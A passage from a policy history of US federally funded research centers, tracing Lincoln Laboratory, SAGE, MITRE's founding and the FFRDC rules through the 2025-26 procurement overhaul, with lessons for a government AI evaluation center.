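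The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line began operating in July 1957 with 58 stations across Alaska and Canada. Physics Today's *Scientists, Security, and Lessons from the Cold War* cites an estimate that the line cost $7 billion in 2004 dollars over its lifetime.

Lincoln's scientists were independent enough to recommend something that the Air Force, their main sponsor, did not want and to criticize its strategy, and they kept their funding. But Lincoln's charter did not require the Air Force to forward their advice. It reached Truman because some of them knew people in other parts of the government. An AI safety center with less famous advisers would need a formal right to report to someone other than its sponsor.

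Oppenheimer, a part-time consultant to the study, lost his security clearance after hearings in 1954 on whether he was a security risk. David Griggs, a former Air Force chief scientist, testified about a "pattern of activities" that included Oppenheimer's support for air defense over the hydrogen bomb. Schaffel thinks the hearings had more to do with Oppenheimer's left-wing connections than with his military views, so the case is not clear evidence of punishment for unwelcome advice. Other scientists could still see that the sponsor's officials might use unwelcome advice against them.

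The Air Force had one fair reason for suspicion, since Lincoln's director helped write a recommendation that would bring Lincoln more work. Today that would count as a possible organizational conflict of interest. But the scientists' main argument holds up better than this suggests. Vandenberg himself came to see early warning as a way to save American bombers from a surprise attack, and by the late 1950s the Air Force treated it as the most important part of air defense.

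### The rival system at Michigan

During the Summer Study dispute, Lincoln was also competing with the University of Michigan to design the national control system. Michigan wanted to improve a British system that stored and displayed radar reports electronically. Its version would add a way to send data between control centers and leave about 25 local centers in charge of the fighting. Lincoln's system would concentrate control in fewer than ten centers.

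The Air Defense Command, which would have to use the system, preferred Michigan's. Its commander, General Benjamin Chidlaw, thought Michigan was using known techniques and called Lincoln's plan "rather nebulous." He suggested Lincoln work on defense against future missiles instead. Analysts at the RAND Corporation considered Lincoln's system more promising for the 1960s but agreed that Michigan's was more likely to meet immediate needs. They also found widespread distrust of Lincoln within the Air Force.

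In January 1953 Killian asked Finletter whether paying for both projects meant that the Air Force had lost faith in Lincoln. He proposed a technical evaluation and said that MIT would withdraw if another organization proved better qualified. He added that the laboratory was a financial risk for MIT and that running it was not the kind of work a university would normally want. Finletter assured him that the Air Force valued Lincoln and that no evaluation was necessary.

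Finletter left office with the Truman administration. On March 28, his successor, Harold Talbott, visited Lincoln, where Hill told him that the laboratory had serious financial problems and trouble attracting top scientists. Less than two weeks later, the Air Force decided to cancel its support for Michigan. General Earle Partridge, who ran Air Force research, told Chidlaw that this was "for reasons which will not be enumerated here."

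Schaffel explains that the Air Force had already spent heavily on Lincoln and would have lost much of that investment if MIT had left. He calls Lincoln's conduct a "power play." Killian had the same kind of leverage that RAND's president later used against the Air Force, although Killian had also offered to let experts judge the work.

The Air Force chose without comparing the two systems in a trial. The Air Defense Command had planned to test Michigan's system near the Great Lakes, and Lincoln did not begin its formal Cape Cod trials until that October. During the competition, Lincoln's representatives had said their system could start operating by 1955, a year before Michigan's. Lincoln's system started in 1958. Chidlaw was right to doubt that schedule, but Michigan's system might have been late too.

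The episode shows a danger in relying on one expert center. The Air Force needed Lincoln's knowledge so badly that it gave up the alternative it could have compared with Lincoln's promises. The same dependence had helped protect the Summer Study scientists when they disagreed with the Air Force.

### The national system

In 1954 the Air Force renamed Lincoln's design the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. Radars sent their reports by telephone line to a regional direction center. A computer there combined them into a picture of the sky, which Air Force operators used to identify aircraft and assign weapons. The computer then sent updated directions to the fighters as their targets moved. Each direction center also exchanged data with its neighbors, so one could take over a target leaving another's area.

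IBM built the computers, which were based on Whirlwind. Each had 49,000 vacuum tubes and weighed 250 tons. Every center had two linked machines so that one could take over if the other failed, and both were down at the same time for less than four hours a year on average. Programming them was such a large job that RAND's programming division grew to about 1,000 people and became a separate nonprofit company.

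In January 1954 the Air Defense Command planned 46 direction centers for about $1.1 billion, with the first to open in January 1957 and the last in January 1961. In June 1956 Lincoln admitted that it was nearly a year behind on the main computer program and that the computers did not have enough memory to follow as many aircraft as the Air Force had specified. Budget cuts and a freeze on military construction caused further delays. The first sector, around New York, began operating on June 26, 1958.

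Congress also balked at the cost. In 1956 the Air Force estimated that telephone lines for the finished system would cost at least $200 million a year, and the House Appropriations Committee ordered an investigation. SAGE became fully operational in 1963 with 24 direction centers, about half the number in the 1954 plan. By then, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, it had cost more than the Manhattan Project.

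### Was SAGE already obsolete?

Rozee (2015) argues in *The Air Force Goes Digital* that the intercontinental ballistic missile had made SAGE obsolete by the time it was finished. The system could not stop missiles and might not have survived a missile attack. Its buildings could withstand only a weak blast, and eight direction centers stood on or near bomber bases and missile sites, which Soviet missiles would probably have hit first. If those missiles had destroyed the centers, SAGE could not have directed fighters against the bombers that followed.

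In 1962 the Soviet Union still had roughly 200 long-range bombers, which made up the largest part of its intercontinental force. SAGE, which was built to stop these bombers, was therefore still useful, although it depended on its centers surviving the first attack. The Air Force kept the system in use until 1983, and it was never tested in an attack.

Defenders of SAGE also cite its contributions to computing. IBM put magnetic-core memory into a commercial computer in 1955, and nearly all computers used it until 1974. The SAGE contract helped turn IBM from a maker of business machines into the world's largest computer manufacturer. Ken Olsen, who had worked at Lincoln, used what he learned there to found the Digital Equipment Corporation, which made small computers popular. SAGE programmers also developed ways to write, test and document programs much larger than any before.

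These benefits are a good answer to the claim that the government wasted its money. They do not show that SAGE would have protected American cities, and a cheaper project might have produced some of the same advances.

After MITRE split off to continue engineering SAGE, Lincoln turned to missile defense and communications. MIT's *Then and now* (2026), marking the laboratory's 75th anniversary, notes that Lincoln is still an FFRDC. The laboratory now spends about $1.5 billion a year on research and development.

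## MITRE's separation from Lincoln Laboratory, 1958

By 1956 Lincoln Laboratory had shown that a SAGE computer could combine radar reports and guide a fighter to a bomber. The Air Force still had to connect the computers to radars, telephone lines, fighters and missiles that other organizations were building. The people who knew the most about doing this worked in Lincoln's computer division, but MIT did not want to employ them for that work. After two years of negotiation, MIT and the Air Force moved them into a new nonprofit corporation, MITRE.

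### The job MIT didn't want

SAGE's designers first assumed that a pilot would hear the computer's instructions over the radio and follow them. The fighters of the 1950s were too fast for this to work well, so the computer had to steer them directly. It also had to steer missiles such as Boeing's Bomarc, which had no pilot. Lincoln's programmers needed precise data on each weapon before they could add that weapon to the computer's program.

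The weapon makers had those data but had little interest in helping. Murphy (1972) explains in *The Early History of the MITRE Corporation*, written with MITRE's support, that the makers had their own schedules and budgets, and a change to suit SAGE could mean redoing finished work. Many also doubted that SAGE would ever work. The Army did not want an Air Force computer to control its Nike missile. Somebody would have to spend years writing specifications, running tests and settling disputes with suppliers for one weapon after another.

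Lincoln's leaders disagreed about whether the laboratory should take on more SAGE work. Jay Forrester, who ran the computer division, advised in October 1955 that Lincoln should withdraw from SAGE after the first few installations. Some of his colleagues wanted to work on defense against ballistic missiles instead, and a limit on Lincoln's size meant it could not do both. In September 1956 its steering committee voted seven to five against MIT taking the job, even if the Air Force provided all the money and authority it needed.

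Forrester's successor, Robert Everett, thought this was a mistake. He argued that systems engineering becomes outdated without research nearby, and that researchers who give up systems work lose their influence over what gets built. By August 1957 his side had won, and Lincoln offered to do the work if the Air Force made it the principal adviser.

MIT's administrators also worried about the university's relations with industry. Julius Stratton, who had run the last remnant of the Radiation Laboratory and was now MIT's acting president, met Air Force Secretary James Douglas in January 1958. Stratton pointed out that the Air Force office in charge would have no real choice but to approve Lincoln's recommendations, so companies, many of which hired MIT's graduates, would see MIT as the one giving them orders. "This cannot be a comfortable position for an educational institution," he said.

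Stratton described the work as industrial engineering, not research, but Everett's argument shows that Lincoln's engineers saw no clear line between the two. The distinction was also convenient for MIT, which had told the Air Force informally in late 1956 that it wanted to stop managing Lincoln altogether. If the SAGE engineers left, MIT could keep the research laboratory without the part that caused friction.

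### The options

In January 1956 representatives of the three armed services agreed that Lincoln should withdraw from SAGE once the Air Force had trained its own staff to take over. But within months Air Force officers were asking Lincoln to stay. A newly assembled group, however able, would not have known SAGE or been used to working together.

Lincoln had the right people, but the command that managed the Air Force's research contracts found the laboratory hard to control because MIT could appeal directly to the secretary. In September 1957 the command rejected Lincoln's offer and began to look for a manufacturer. About 13 companies attended a conference on the job in October, and the selection board chose RCA.

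Douglas turned RCA down. Murphy reports rumors that RCA's competitors had refused to share trade secrets with it, and that RCA lost interest when it learned that the contract would bar it from supplying equipment for the air defense system. The telephone company AT&T was willing to help but not to take charge. The System Development Corporation, the nonprofit that wrote SAGE's computer programs, also offered to do the job, but Lincoln's engineers thought it badly underestimated the work.

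At the January meeting, Stratton and Douglas agreed that MIT would do the work temporarily while it set up a new organization to take over. Douglas cared most about keeping the SAGE engineers together, and this was the only plan that had a good chance of doing so and also satisfied MIT. An RCA contract would probably have broken up the team. Conflicts of interest helped rule out a manufacturer, but they were not the main reason MITRE was created.

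MIT wanted a group of large companies to own the new organization, preferably companies with no air defense business. In May 1958, Vannevar Bush proposed the idea to representatives of several companies, including DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey, at a club in New York. They were not interested, so MIT modeled the organization on the RAND Corporation instead.

### Charter, board and first contract

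James McCormack, an MIT vice president, and William Webster, a power company executive and RAND trustee, incorporated MITRE in Delaware in July 1958. It had no shareholders. A small group of members chose the trustees, and at first the two groups were the same people. The charter initially allowed MITRE to work only for the federal government.

Four of the first ten trustees had ties to MIT, four had ties to RAND or the System Development Corporation, and Webster had ties to both. The tenth was MITRE's president, Clair Halligan, who was on leave from AT&T's Bell Telephone Laboratories. Another trustee was an AT&T director. MITRE sold no equipment, but AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, was a major SAGE contractor.

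Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, disliked the RAND model. According to McCormack, Quarles thought RAND "seemed to grow forever in cost and range of interests" and that the Air Force was not wise enough to control it. Nobody owned a nonprofit corporation of this kind, and if MITRE closed, its members could give its assets to another nonprofit. In 1962 MITRE changed its charter to give the president of the United States 60 days to claim those assets for the government.

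The first contract, for an estimated $12.98 million, was between the Air Force and MIT, which subcontracted the work to MITRE. The parties argued for months about MITRE's fee, the sum it would receive on top of its costs. MIT asked for 14%, and an Air Force negotiator agreed to 10%. Other officials then insisted on 6% but offered to reimburse many of MITRE's other expenses directly.

The dispute was about control, because MITRE could spend its fee as it liked, including on its own research, but would have to justify every reimbursed expense to the Air Force. McCormack warned that the officials' plan would produce "a captive organization." In the end MITRE got 10% on the first $5 million and a lower rate on the rest. Murphy thinks this weakened MITRE in the long run, because it established that a nonprofit's fee should depend on what it could show it needed. The Air Force later made such corporations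 negotiate their fees every year.

Everett moved to MITRE on October 1, 1958. On January 1, 1959, 485 more Lincoln employees followed, including 193 professional staff. The move was voluntary, and two groups from the computer division stayed at Lincoln. MITRE received its first direct Air Force contract on August 1.

In a secret memorandum of November 1958, MITRE (1958) listed 20 tasks for its first years, including fitting Bomarc, Nike and several models of fighter into SAGE, connecting the Arctic warning radars, and joining air defense with civilian air traffic control. MITRE expected to spend $35 million in fiscal 1960. It also warned that its Air Force sponsor had authority only over Air Force equipment, and that if the Army or the Navy did not cooperate, the combined system would suffer in ways good engineering could not fix.

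### Why an adviser shouldn't sell equipment

An engineer checking whether a fighter will respond correctly to SAGE's signals needs to know in detail how the fighter's controls and the radio link work, including things their makers hide from competitors. If the engineer's employer sells similar equipment, the makers have good reason to withhold this information, because the employer could use it to win the next contract. Even if they share it, the employer profits when the engineer recommends its products. An adviser on purchases should therefore not make or sell the kinds of products it judges, or form partnerships with companies that do.

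The first part of this argument has better evidence than the rumors about RCA. In the 1950s a small consulting group advised Air Force planners, and companies willingly gave it confidential technical information. Then Melpar, which sold test equipment to the armed services, bought the group's parent firm. According to Murphy, it soon became clear that the group could not do its job as part of Melpar, and in July 1958 RAND helped turn it into a separate nonprofit, Analytic Services.

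Douglas Aircraft had given up RAND because it feared losing sales, and the Office of Technology Assessment reports that Douglas's competitors were suspicious of the arrangement. The office attributes the objectivity of today's centers to their "having renounced any possibility of selling products to the federal government."

MITRE sold no equipment, however, it still had to sell its own services. Everett and his deputy, John Jacobs, wrote in February 1958 that the new corporation must be able to continue after the bomber threat ended and look for work beyond the Air Force, because good engineers would not join an organization with a short life. They were probably right, but the need for continuing work gave MITRE a reason to favor projects that required more systems engineering. Its staff had also spent years on SAGE and believed in it. The Air Force wanted them partly for that confidence,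 which would have made it harder for them to recommend abandoning SAGE.

Anyone who tests unreleased AI models from competing developers will need the same kind of access to trade secrets, so the same argument applies.

### Aerospace and the System Development Corporation

The Air Force's missile program relied on a profit-making adviser for longer. From 1954 the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation provided the program's systems engineering and technical direction, guiding the work of other contractors. By the time MIT was planning MITRE, critics were complaining that the company took advantage of its special relationship with the Air Force.

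In 1958 Ramo-Wooldridge moved its missile engineering into a subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories, which also made a profit. In September 1959 the Air Force secretary asked a committee to review how the service managed its missile and space programs, including the subsidiary's role, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Report of the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee*. More members of Congress were also concluding that no profit-making company should have such a privileged position. In response, the Air Force created a nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, in June 1960 to continue the missile engineering.

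Both disputes led to the same type of nonprofit because MIT had thought this kind of work unsuitable for a university and Congress thought it unsuitable for a profit-making company. Aerospace's charter addressed one of Quarles's concerns from the start by requiring that its assets go to the government if it closed. The corporation still runs an FFRDC for the Defense Department, and that center spent $1.3 billion of federal research money in FY2024.

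A division of RAND began helping Lincoln program SAGE in April 1955. In November 1956 it became a separate corporation, the System Development Corporation, with a $20 million contract to continue the work, according to MITRE's *The SAGE Story*. RAND, like MIT, had found the work a distraction from research. The new corporation hoped to become the Air Force's adviser on the whole air defense system, but in 1958 Stratton insisted that MITRE be the principal adviser. The System Development Corporation later became a commercial firm, so an organization that starts as a nonprofit may not remain one.

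### Less freedom, more sponsors

The SAGE engineers lost some of their independence when they separated from MIT. They could no longer ask MIT's president to take a disagreement to the secretary of the Air Force, as they could at Lincoln, and they had no similar protector at MITRE. In 1960 the Air Force reorganized its research command and began to supervise MITRE much more closely. Some engineers complained of working in a "goldfish bowl." The Air Force also gave the engineers repair jobs on systems they had not designed and let them know that their opinions were not always welcome.

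Murphy connects the change to the public mood. Fear of attack after the Soviet Union launched its first satellites in 1957 had persuaded officials to tolerate independent experts, but by 1960 they were more concerned with managing contractors. A nonprofit could still win such a contest, as RAND's president did in the early 1960s by threatening to close RAND. But RAND had received its starting capital from the Ford Foundation, while MITRE had begun with almost nothing except its Air Force work.

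Other sponsors offered some protection. MITRE worked on air traffic control for the Federal Aviation Agency from its early years, and by April 1962 it had a division for that work. In October 1963 it set up another group near Washington to help design the national military command system, according to MITRE's *Research & Experimentation 1960-1964*.

MITRE now operates six FFRDCs. The table shows how much federal research money each spent in FY2024, using figures from Gallo.

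| Center | Main sponsor | FY2024 spending (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Defense Department | $1,431.7 |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury, Veterans Affairs and Social Security | $281.2 |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security | $250.3 |
| CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | Department of Health and Human Services | $248.8 |
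| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Department of Transportation | $163.8 |
| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | National Institute of Standards and Technology | $23.6 |

MITRE's centers together spent about $2.4 billion, 60% of it at the defense center. MITRE could survive losing any of the smaller centers, but losing the defense center would be a disaster. The government would also have trouble replacing MITRE, which runs four of the five federal systems engineering centers. In August 2025, the Defense Department extended its support for the Air Force's work at MITRE through September 2026 without competition, for up to $584 million, according to HigherGov.

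MITRE's AI security work includes ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, such as tampering with their training data. Competing companies can use it without worrying that MITRE is promoting a rival security product.

### Could companies do this work now?

Some business leaders resented these nonprofits from the beginning because they thought the work belonged to private industry. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, still makes a version of this complaint. In 2012 it argued, according to Gallo, that companies were now at least as good at systems engineering as the FFRDCs. The council says that a 2009 law on weapons purchasing led to a sizable number of independent companies with no conflicts of interest. If so, the government no longer has the reason it had in 1958 to avoid using companies for this work. The council's members would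 gain if companies took over the work, though the argument could still be right.

The Defense Science Board, an official advisory panel, had already concluded in 1997 that the lack of competition for much of the centers' work was unjustified. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, a Pentagon advisory panel of business leaders and managers, partly agreed with the companies. It found that they could now provide most of the technical services that once only an FFRDC could offer. But it also found that there were often "sound reasons" to use an FFRDC, such as avoiding conflicts of interest, protecting confidential information about competitors, and drawing on long experience. Because the board's members came from business, their support for the centers is more persuasive than MITRE's statements about its own objectivity.

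A company that sells only advice could meet the conflict-of-interest test today but might not in 20 years, because a manufacturer could buy it or its owners could decide to sell products. The System Development Corporation's history shows that nonprofit status does not guarantee continued compliance either. An FFRDC's agreement with its sponsor offers more protection, because the sponsor can decline to renew it.

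The government could write similar limits into a contract with a company, and some companies might accept them for work that lasts a few years. But a large manufacturer would have to give up future sales, which RCA was rumored to be unwilling to do in 1957.

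## How the contract laboratory became a legal category, 1961–1990

When MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation opened, no government-wide rule defined this kind of organization, so each sponsoring agency wrote its own terms. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that agencies and centers usually settled even basic questions case by case, including who owned a center's assets and who could release its studies. Over the next three decades, the government gave these organizations a common name and then a common set of rules.

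### The complaints and the Bell Report

Many early complaints were about money. The centers could pay more than the civil service, so people on the same project sometimes earned very different salaries. This added to a belief that the centers were expensive, even though they made no profit.

Fees caused similar trouble. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so critics could ask why it needed anything beyond its costs. Davey (2003), in *Department of Homeland Security*, a Congressional Research Service report, gives the usual answer that centers have some ordinary business expenses the government recognizes but doesn't reimburse directly.

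A more serious complaint was that agencies had contracted out their judgment along with the work. Max Golden, the Air Force's general counsel, said in a statement quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* that the service had separated technical management first from hardware production and then from the profit motive. These changes reduced conflicts of interest, but the judgment still came from outside the government.

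In 1961 President Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to review the government's use of research contractors. Bell's group included Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, the head of NASA, and Jerome Wiesner, who had left the Research Laboratory of Electronics to become Kennedy's science adviser. Most of its members ran agencies that could not have done their jobs without contractors. Unsurprisingly, the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government contracting for research and development* (1962), known as the Bell Report, recommended that the government continue to rely heavily on contractors.

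The Bell Report's main warning was that government officials needed enough expertise to keep a contractor's technical advice from becoming the decision. Stratton had described the same danger at Lincoln in 1958. The report found "a serious trend toward eroding the competence of the Government's research and development establishments," according to Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021). The report attributed this trend partly to contractors, who were competing with the government for the same few experts. The government was in effect funding this competition for the people it needed to supervise its contractors.

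The report recommended giving government laboratories more important and challenging work, giving their directors more authority, loosening civil-service rules and raising salaries. A subcommittee of the Defense Science Board (1962) agreed with most of its conclusions, and the full board unanimously approved the subcommittee's report that September.

Seven years later GAO, Congress's auditing office, found that better salaries and other steps had improved the government's capabilities. Universities, nonprofits and companies had also become much more capable. Most agencies told the auditors that the government should consider another of the Bell Report's ideas, a government "institute" with some of a nonprofit's freedom. Such an institute would have addressed the complaint about outsourced judgment more directly than a contract laboratory could.

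### The memorandum of 1967

The centers' old name, Federal Contract Research Center, was so informal that the Office of Technology Assessment's history spells out the abbreviation FCRC in three different ways. In November 1967, the chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology, which coordinated research policy across agencies, sent the science agencies a memorandum that introduced the name "federally funded research and development center." Gallo lists the criteria it set. A center had to:

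- do basic research, applied research or development, or manage such work;
- be a separate corporation or a separate unit within its parent organization;
- work under the direction of the federal government;
- get at least 70% of its funding from the government, typically from one agency;
- have a long-term relationship with that agency, of about five years or more;
- use facilities that the government mostly owned or had paid for under the contract; and
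- have an average annual budget of at least $500,000.

Officials used these criteria to decide which organizations to count as FFRDCs. The criteria did not cover conflicts of interest or objectivity, and the only one that dealt with control required federal direction. A center could meet all seven and still tell its sponsor what the sponsor wanted to hear. The requirement for a separate unit did make it easier to distinguish the center from its parent, which mattered when the parent was a university with its own views about military research.

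### The protests at MIT

In 1969 students and some faculty protested against military research at MIT. They directed much of their anger at two laboratories, Lincoln and the Instrumentation Laboratory. The engineer Charles Stark Draper had founded the Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's Polaris missiles. It was in Cambridge, close to campus, while Lincoln was miles away.

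MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a review panel under William Pounds, the dean of MIT's management school. The panel recommended that MIT keep both laboratories, give them more civilian work, and set up a standing committee to review their projects. The committee would have given the university a say in what the laboratories worked on, which MIT had mostly left to the scientists and their sponsors.

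In 1970 Johnson decided to separate the Instrumentation Laboratory from MIT and keep Lincoln. The Instrumentation Laboratory took Draper's name and became an independent nonprofit in 1973. After the separation, it continued its weapons work outside MIT's control.

Draper Laboratory no longer had to satisfy a campus committee, but its staff, like the SAGE engineers who moved to MITRE, lost a university president who could take their side in a dispute with a military sponsor. Draper is not an FFRDC today, so it can compete freely for contracts and depends on winning them.

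Lincoln stayed connected to MIT and so kept the kind of leverage Killian had used against the Air Force in 1953. The connection also let people at MIT keep objecting to Lincoln's work, though its distance from campus made the objections easier to manage. A university that runs an AI center with classified projects could face the same objections, and distance would help there too.

### From policy letter to regulation

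The 1967 memorandum left each agency to regulate its own centers. In 1984 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which sets purchasing policy for the whole government, issued Policy Letter 84-1 on how agencies should establish, use and evaluate FFRDCs. In 1990 its principles became section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook. Agencies now use a reworded version, the *FAR Overhaul* text, which works in nearly the same way.

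An agency that wants a new center must first verify that existing sources can't effectively meet its need. It must publish a notice asking for comments at least 90 days before it issues the contract, unless a law requires the center. It must also notify the White House science office and get approval from the agency's head. If the new center would run on money appropriated to the Defense Department, the agency must report to Congress and wait 60 days.

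This need test mainly helps the government direct the center, because the sponsor defines the need and judges the alternatives. It also lets companies argue that they could do the work. The one benefit to the center is that the sponsor has to define the center's mission clearly enough to separate its work from that of other contractors, and the center can use that definition to refuse unrelated jobs.

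The rule also turns the Bell Report's warning into a condition for establishing a center. The sponsor must first ensure that the government has enough expertise to evaluate the center's work adequately and objectively. For an AI center, the government would need officials who could tell a good evaluation of a frontier model from a bad one.

The sponsoring agency must also keep its funding reasonably steady, which supports technical independence by making sudden cuts harder to justify. But the rule allows for changes in the agency's needs, and the agency decides what those are.

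### Access, and the limits that come with it

A center has special access to government employees and facilities as well as confidential data. This access lets a sponsor direct the center to work central to the sponsor's mission, and it lets the center independently check what the sponsor and its suppliers say against the underlying data. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it also helps security, because a center that has seen secret intelligence about a threat can write specifications for a weapon without revealing the intelligence to every company that might build it.

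However, the rule doesn't let a center force a company to provide information. This was a small problem for centers that studied aircraft or radios, because the military was buying them and could make disclosure a condition of the purchase. It is a bigger problem for AI models that companies build mainly for other customers.

The ban on organizational conflicts of interest protects a center's independence from industry, but not from its sponsor. The center must disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor, including any embarrassing findings, which is reasonable because the government paid for the work. This duty doesn't require the sponsor to share those findings with anyone else.

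The ban on competing with private firms also helps keep centers independent of industry, for the same reasons that kept MITRE from selling equipment. But the ban makes it hard for a center to replace a sponsor it has offended. A center can work for other federal agencies only if the private sector can't do the job and its sponsoring agreement allows the work, so the sponsor can limit the center's other sources of money.

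### The exemption from competition

Federal agencies normally have to let all qualified suppliers compete for a contract. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 lets an agency skip competition to establish or maintain a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). Davey reports that supporters argue this lets the government choose the best proposal instead of the cheapest one.

An agency may still hold a competition to choose who runs a center. In September 2003, for example, the Department of Homeland Security asked organizations that wanted to run its planned center to submit statements of up to 400 words, and intended to request full proposals later. Once an agency has chosen an operator, the exemption lets it keep the center going without another competition.

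The exemption gives the sponsor a dependable group of experts who know its problems, and it frees the experts from having to please whoever awards the next small contract. It also removes the chance to compare rival bids. The Air Force had given up a similar comparison in 1953, when it dropped Michigan's air defense system. Congress has partly made up for the missing competition by capping spending or staff at some centers, which controls the total cost but doesn't show whether another organization would have done better work.

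### The sponsoring agreement

Every center needs a written agreement with its sponsor. The agreement, or the sponsor's policies, must cover the center's purpose, what happens to its assets and debts if the relationship ends, how it may use any money it has saved, the ban on competing for federal contracts, and whether it may work for others. The provision on assets deals in advance with a problem that MITRE had to fix by changing its charter.

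The agreement mostly helps the sponsor direct the center, although a written purpose also protects the center from a sponsor that wants to use its staff for something else. The list of required terms doesn't mention publication, and it gives the center no right to appeal to Congress or another agency when its sponsor ignores a warning. A center founded under the present rules might have to rely on personal contacts, as the Summer Study scientists did in 1952. A sponsor could agree to stronger terms, since the list is only a minimum.

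Davey explains that the center's trustees choose its director, with some input from the sponsor, and the director hires the staff. An agency official who dislikes a report therefore can't simply reassign its author. This arrangement may protect technical independence more than the general instruction to be objective does.

### Renewal and closure

A renewable five-year term is long enough for a center to recruit people and learn a subject, and short enough for the sponsor to correct a mistake. The law that created the Homeland Security Institute, an FFRDC, required it to close three years after the law took effect, and Davey reports concerns that this shorter limit would make it difficult to recruit the best people.

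Before each renewal, the sponsor must conduct a comprehensive review of whether the need still exists, whether someone else could meet it, how well the center has performed, whether its managers control costs, and whether the center still meets the conditions for being an FFRDC. The head of the agency then decides whether to continue sponsoring it.

The sponsor conducts the review, which must assess the center's ability to stay objective and independent. A sponsor is well placed to notice if a center has become too close to industry, but not if it has become too agreeable to the sponsor. The review therefore gives the sponsor strong control over the center's direction but does little to guarantee its independence, unless the sponsor brings in outsiders.

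If a sponsor decides to leave, it must tell the other agencies that use the center and let them take over the sponsorship, so a center with several satisfied customers could survive a quarrel with its sponsor. If no agency takes over, the government must phase out the FFRDC, but the organization itself doesn't have to close. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, most of the Defense Department's former centers lost their FFRDC status but continued to operate, as the Applied Physics Laboratory did.

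### Has the rewriting since 2025 changed the rules?

Executive Order 14275 (2025) began a rewrite of the whole federal purchasing rulebook. On July 24, 2025, the council in charge posted new text for Part 35, which covers research contracts (*New Model Deviation Text Posted*, 2025). Agencies can use such text before it becomes a formal regulation by issuing a "class deviation," a standing permission to depart from the official version. In *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*, the Department of Defense told its contracting officers to use the new text from February 1, 2026.

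The FFRDC rules moved from section 35.017 to sections 35.401 through 35.409. The law firm Crowell & Moring marked up the old text to show every change. Most of the changes replace formal language with plainer words, but a few could affect how centers operate.

| Subject | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| **Using special access to compete with firms** | This is "not the Government's intent." | Centers "must not" do it. |
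| **Work for other agencies** | The sponsor is responsible for making sure the work fits the center's mission. | The work must still fit the mission, but the text no longer makes the sponsor responsible for this. |
| **Notice of a new center** | The agency must publish the notices that another section requires. | The agency must publish at least one notice, 90 days or more in advance. |

The stricter wording on competition probably changes little, because sponsoring agreements already had to forbid centers from bidding against companies. The change on work for other agencies may matter more. If nobody has a clear duty to check that such work fits a center's original mission, the center could more easily drift from it.

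The rewrite also removed general advice on research contracts. The old text said contractors needed "reasonable flexibility and minimum administrative burden," and that officials should leave them room for creativity. This resembled the NDRC's wartime practice of stating a problem and letting scientists choose the method. Another deleted passage required certain loosely defined contracts with universities and nonprofits to state that the contractor had primary responsibility for the research. The overhaul generally moves advice and rules that no statute requires into nonbinding guidance, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*.

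The council proposed a permanent version of Part 35 on September 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The proposal gave no date for a final rule. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the formal proposals go further than the interim text, so the details for FFRDCs could still change. The exemption from competition is more secure because Congress enacted it and the council can't repeal it.

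## Government direction and technical independence in practice, 1990–2026

The federal rules of 1990 require each center to be objective and independent, and let its sponsor judge whether it has been. Since then, Congress, its auditors and several advisory panels have reviewed the centers many times. They have learned a lot about whether sponsors control costs and follow procedures, but much less about whether centers give honest advice when it is unwelcome.

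In 1992 a Senate subcommittee blamed weak and inconsistent federal controls for the wasteful or inappropriate use of millions of dollars at FFRDCs, according to Gallo. That was a small amount compared with the roughly $7 billion in federal research money the centers received in fiscal 1996. But Congress was already worried that the Defense Department used its centers inefficiently, and in the 1990s it began to limit how much work those centers could do.

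### The "what" and the "how"

A panel of experts assembled by the Institute for Defense Analyses said that the best sponsors "set only 'the what' (research objectives to be met)" and let laboratories work out "the how", meaning the specific projects and procedures. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the panel in its proposal for a National AI Laboratory. Under this division of labor, an agency might ask whether a new AI model could help someone make a nerve agent, and the laboratory would design the tests.

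The institute runs FFRDCs itself, so it benefits if sponsors let the centers choose their methods. Howieson writes in *Policies of Federal Security Laboratories* that the institute's panels on national security laboratories included current and former laboratory directors, who have the same interest. But the panels also included agency officials, and in 2015 a commission on the Energy Department's laboratories endorsed a similar division of responsibility.

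Sponsors have sometimes failed even to tell laboratories what to work on. The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) surveyed reviews of the Energy Department's laboratories from 1995 to 2010. Many of the reviewers blamed the department for giving the laboratories too little direction. In 1995 one advisory group said the laboratories had no clearly defined missions. Without such missions, scientists have plenty of freedom but can't tell which of their projects the government needs.

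Howieson's panelists also concluded that laboratories run by civil servants, by universities and as FFRDCs all included both excellent and substandard ones. If they are right, FFRDC status does not guarantee a good laboratory, and much depends on how the sponsor uses its powers.

### Approving each task

At a defense center, the office that wants a study usually pays for it, but a separate "primary sponsor" is responsible for the center and must approve every project. According to GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022), the primary sponsor must determine that the work suits the center and that only that center can meet the need.

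Other departments have similar procedures. GAO's *Federal Research* (2008) examined eight centers sponsored by four departments, using site visits, interviews with officials and the contracts. All four departments reviewed individual projects. At the Department of Health and Human Services, several officials had to approve each request, and the Energy Department required written authorization for every project it funded.

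These approvals help keep a center from taking work that a company could do. They also mean a center that suspects a problem usually needs an official's agreement before investigating it.

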